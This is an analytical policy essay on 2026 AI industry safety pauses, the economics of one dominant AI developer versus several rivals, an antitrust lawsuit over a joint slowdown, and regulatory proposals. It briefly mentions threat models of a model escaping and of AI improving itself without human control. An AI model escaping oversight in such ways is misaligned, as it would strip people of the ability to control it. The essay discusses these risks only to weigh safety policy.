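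OpenAI accepted that cost even though it had close competitors. Nolan observes that the two companies now seem to be competing to be more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable model. Both were reportedly preparing to go public at the time, and another breach would have badly hurt those plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

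In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They were asking for government help, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but they are also in a good position to know about it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects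 such as alignment. Even six weeks of their time would add more than 11 person-years of work to those projects.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. However, the AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

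The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use everything the company learned in November and December, so the finished model should be better than one whose training started earlier. If this is right, the delay also shortens Anthropic's technical lead by much less than six weeks, although the company may still lose some sales by having the new model later.

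The number of days the pause delays progress is also a poor measure of what it achieves. Its stated purpose is to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks might be enough to fix a particular weakness even if progress hardly slows. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether the pause fixed one. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

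The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the same essay contained other announcements, but it counts against the idea that any sign of restraint scares off shareholders.

One of those announcements was that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the delay in pretraining. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the policy would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence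 by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't provide independent confirmation.

Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution, because Anthropic describes its 14 days as an experiment. But if Amodei thinks 60 days is right when everyone has to wait, competition is the most likely reason Anthropic isn't waiting that long now.

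## Would one dominant AI firm be safer than several rivals?

A developer with no close rivals could wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, because nobody would overtake it in the meantime. This is the simplest argument for letting one company dominate AI, but such a company would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Some people therefore prefer a third arrangement, in which several companies compete on everything except safety, although competition law makes this harder to arrange.

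### The case for a single leader

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million of profit a month. Releasing it two months late would cost a monopolist $1 billion. A company with rivals would lose the same $1 billion and may also permanently lose some customers during the wait. If those customers were worth $100 million a month for three years, the delay would cost another $3.6 billion. The same logic applies in Gan's race model, where competing developers are much less willing to accept another month of delay.

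One company is also easier to supervise than several. A government with 60 qualified inspectors can send all of them to a single developer but only 12 to each of five. Having a single developer also means fewer copies of the most dangerous technology for thieves to steal and fewer chances for a model to escape.

Even without a monopoly, a small number of companies would find it easier to keep an agreement. Economists' standard model of a cartel shows why. Suppose n equal firms agree to hold back. A firm that keeps the agreement earns 1/n of the market's profit in every period. A firm that breaks it takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a dollar earned one period later is worth δ today, keeping the agreement pays when

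(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In a model of price-fixing, two firms will keep an agreement to hold back if a dollar next period is worth at least 50 cents to them today, but with five firms it must be worth at least 80 cents. Cooperation could be harder in AI. If a firm could win the market permanently by breaking the agreement, even two firms would not keep it, however much they valued future profits.

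### The case against

Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could eventually do all intellectual work, the market for models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would gain enormous political influence as well as profit. That weakens the argument about inspectors, who are useful only if the government can act on what they find. Acting against a powerful company can already take years. The US government sued Google in 2020, and the remedies are still under appeal. A government that ran its hospitals, tax offices and army on one company's models could hardly order the company to switch them off.

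Governments have long experience regulating monopolies such as electricity suppliers. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing some of those rules, such as requiring a dominant developer to offer similar customers the same terms. This would limit some economic abuses, but it wouldn't reveal whether the models were safe. It might also come too late. Korinek and Vipra point out that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers a company only after it has met the law's criteria for three years.

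When everyone depends on one product, a fault in it affects everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

Suppose ten banks use AI to approve payments, and each model has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day. If the banks use ten unrelated models, one bank's model fails about every 100 days, but all ten practically never fail together. If they share one model, all ten banks are affected on the same day about once every three years. Each bank has the same number of failures on average, but customers can switch to another bank during a failure only if the models are unrelated.

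Real rivals give less protection than this, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Variety also helps only against failures that do the most harm when they happen at the same time. If a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds to the danger.

Rivals also let regulators compare one company's claims with another's. If OpenAI were the only developer and had told a regulator that its new monitoring would double the computing needed for training, instead of adding about 20 percent, the regulator would have struggled to disprove it. Rivals sometimes expose each other's faults, too. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, including weaknesses that each company had less reason to publicize in its own.

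Finally, a monopolist has less to fear from unhappy users. The Americans who deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the defence department could move to Claude. If there had been only one good assistant, they would have had to keep using it or do without.

### Why dominance might not end the race

Google had about 90 percent of web search when ChatGPT appeared, and it still hurried to release Bard. A large market share doesn't give a company much time for safety work if other companies are close behind in technology. A developer with a four-month lead can spend about four months on extra safety work before a rival catches up, whether it has 40 percent of the customers or 95 percent, though with 95 percent it has more customers to lose.

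Amodei thinks a company that wants to lead responsibly can do more to improve other companies' safety practices if it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

One firm would also have to become dominant first. In the two-firm race described earlier, the risk of disaster rose with the winner's share of the prize. A government that promised to tolerate a monopoly for the sake of safety would increase that share, and therefore the risk, until one firm had won. Merging the existing developers would avoid this race, but the government would have to trust whoever ran the merged company.

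A monopoly would make AI safer only if the leader were far enough ahead to stop worrying about entrants and someone could still make it use that lead for safety. The first condition doesn't hold today, since the best models are roughly tied. The second would become harder to meet as the leader grew more powerful. Monopoly is therefore a poor goal, although the danger of having many developers is real.

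### The September slowdown and the lawsuit

In the two-firm race, both companies would do better if they agreed to go slowly. The leading developers seemed to be moving toward such an agreement in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging them to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

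Amodei wrote that certain safety discussions between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

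On September 18, four people who pay for AI assistants sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want a court order against the agreement and damages of three times their losses. The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and Stan notes that it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance.

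*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They have no objection to a company that slows down by itself.

### How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares how much an agreement harms competition with how much it helps it. A joint promise to delay the release of better products resembles an agreement to produce less, which courts usually treat harshly.

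Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition serves the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. This may be why the complaint in *Buist* doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

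The companies could point out that four executives can publicly share an opinion without having agreed to anything, and that American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work could be more awkward for OpenAI, depending on what the companies discussed.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had met to discuss technical standards and used the talks to hold back a technology that would have reduced pollution, and AI firms could misuse talks on safety in a similar way.

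Article 101 allows an exception if an agreement brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to prove all of this. An agreement to slow AI development might qualify if it lasted a fixed time and dealt with a specific danger, but an open-ended promise to go slower would be hard to defend.

The table applies these general principles to AI companies. Courts have hardly tested them in this field, so the ratings are rough.

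| What rivals do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides separately to pause | Low |
| Warn each other about a dangerous flaw or attack | Low |
| Develop safety tests through an open standards body | Usually low |
| Jointly ask for a law that slows everyone down | Low, especially in the US |
| Tell each other their launch dates, prices or training plans | High |
| Agree to delay training or releases | Very high |

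A company can't check whether its rivals are slowing down without learning something about their training plans. An independent body could collect the plans and report only whether each company had kept its promise to slow down. That would reduce the risk from sharing information, but the promise itself could still be illegal.

#### Would an exemption help?

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about such an exemption. Most opposed it, and the most common view was that guidance from the competition authorities would be enough. One pointed to a long history of companies using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the ruling on engineers might prevent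 authorities from weighing safety against competition.

One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented *Buist*. A statutory exemption could block private suits, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

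### Would the 2026 proposals bind the leaders or protect them?

| Proposal | Date | What it contains | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter from AI company employees | July | US support for an international effort to pace automated AI research | A request |
| White House accord | September 29 | Internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards | Voluntary |
| Amodei's plan | November 30 | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period and limits on the pace of development | Would be law |
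| OpenAI's memo | November 30 | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | A request |

*Pacing the Frontier* does little to protect the leading companies, because it calls for tools to slow automated research and puts no new costs on startups. The letter is also not binding. Its main legal effect so far, which may have been unintended, is that the plaintiffs in *Buist* cite it as a sign that the companies' coordination began months before September.

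#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

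If the companies choose their own outside auditors, those auditors could become lenient to keep their clients, as New York's garages did with emissions tests. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors to companies.

The accord hardly restrains the leading companies because it doesn't limit how fast they can move, and it does little to protect them because a startup can ignore it. That could change, since Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. For now, the president's support doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about and gone along with it.

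#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants the waiting period to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would also let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

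David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making small custom models cannot. In September he had accused the AI companies of wanting to form a cartel.

The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover everyone. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent from a startup that earns $50 million. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the audit would take at most 4 percent of a covered company's revenue. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so they might not cover many of the small custom models that Sacks worries about.

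But a high threshold could exempt some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A small company could adapt a very capable open-weight model without spending much on training. The law would then have to either cover that company, which revives Sacks's objection, or restrict the release of the original model. Korinek and Vipra accept that severe risks could eventually justify such restrictions, even though open models are very useful for competition.

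The waiting period would affect the leaders differently than an audit would. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both have to wait 60 days before using each new model in research, the gap stays at three months. If the rule covers only models at the frontier, the follower can catch up by as much as two months while the leader waits, though the follower will also have to wait once it reaches the frontier.

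OpenAI's proposal could reduce the leaders' advantage further. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards work before they cross each new threshold of ability. While the leader is stuck at a threshold, followers can catch up. But if the proof is very expensive, only the richest companies may be able to cross.

Some critics want regulation but don't trust these companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Sacks also doubts the independence of METR, a nonprofit Amodei suggested as an evaluator, because METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

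The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. The columnist, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of the piece. The argument is still reasonable. Liability burdens small companies less than a fixed audit fee does, although it works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible.

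A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so Amodei's motives can't settle whether his plan is good. The details matter more, especially who chooses the evaluators and which companies have to wait. Congress would have to decide both, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that the Democrats take control of both houses in January, which may give the proposals a better chance.
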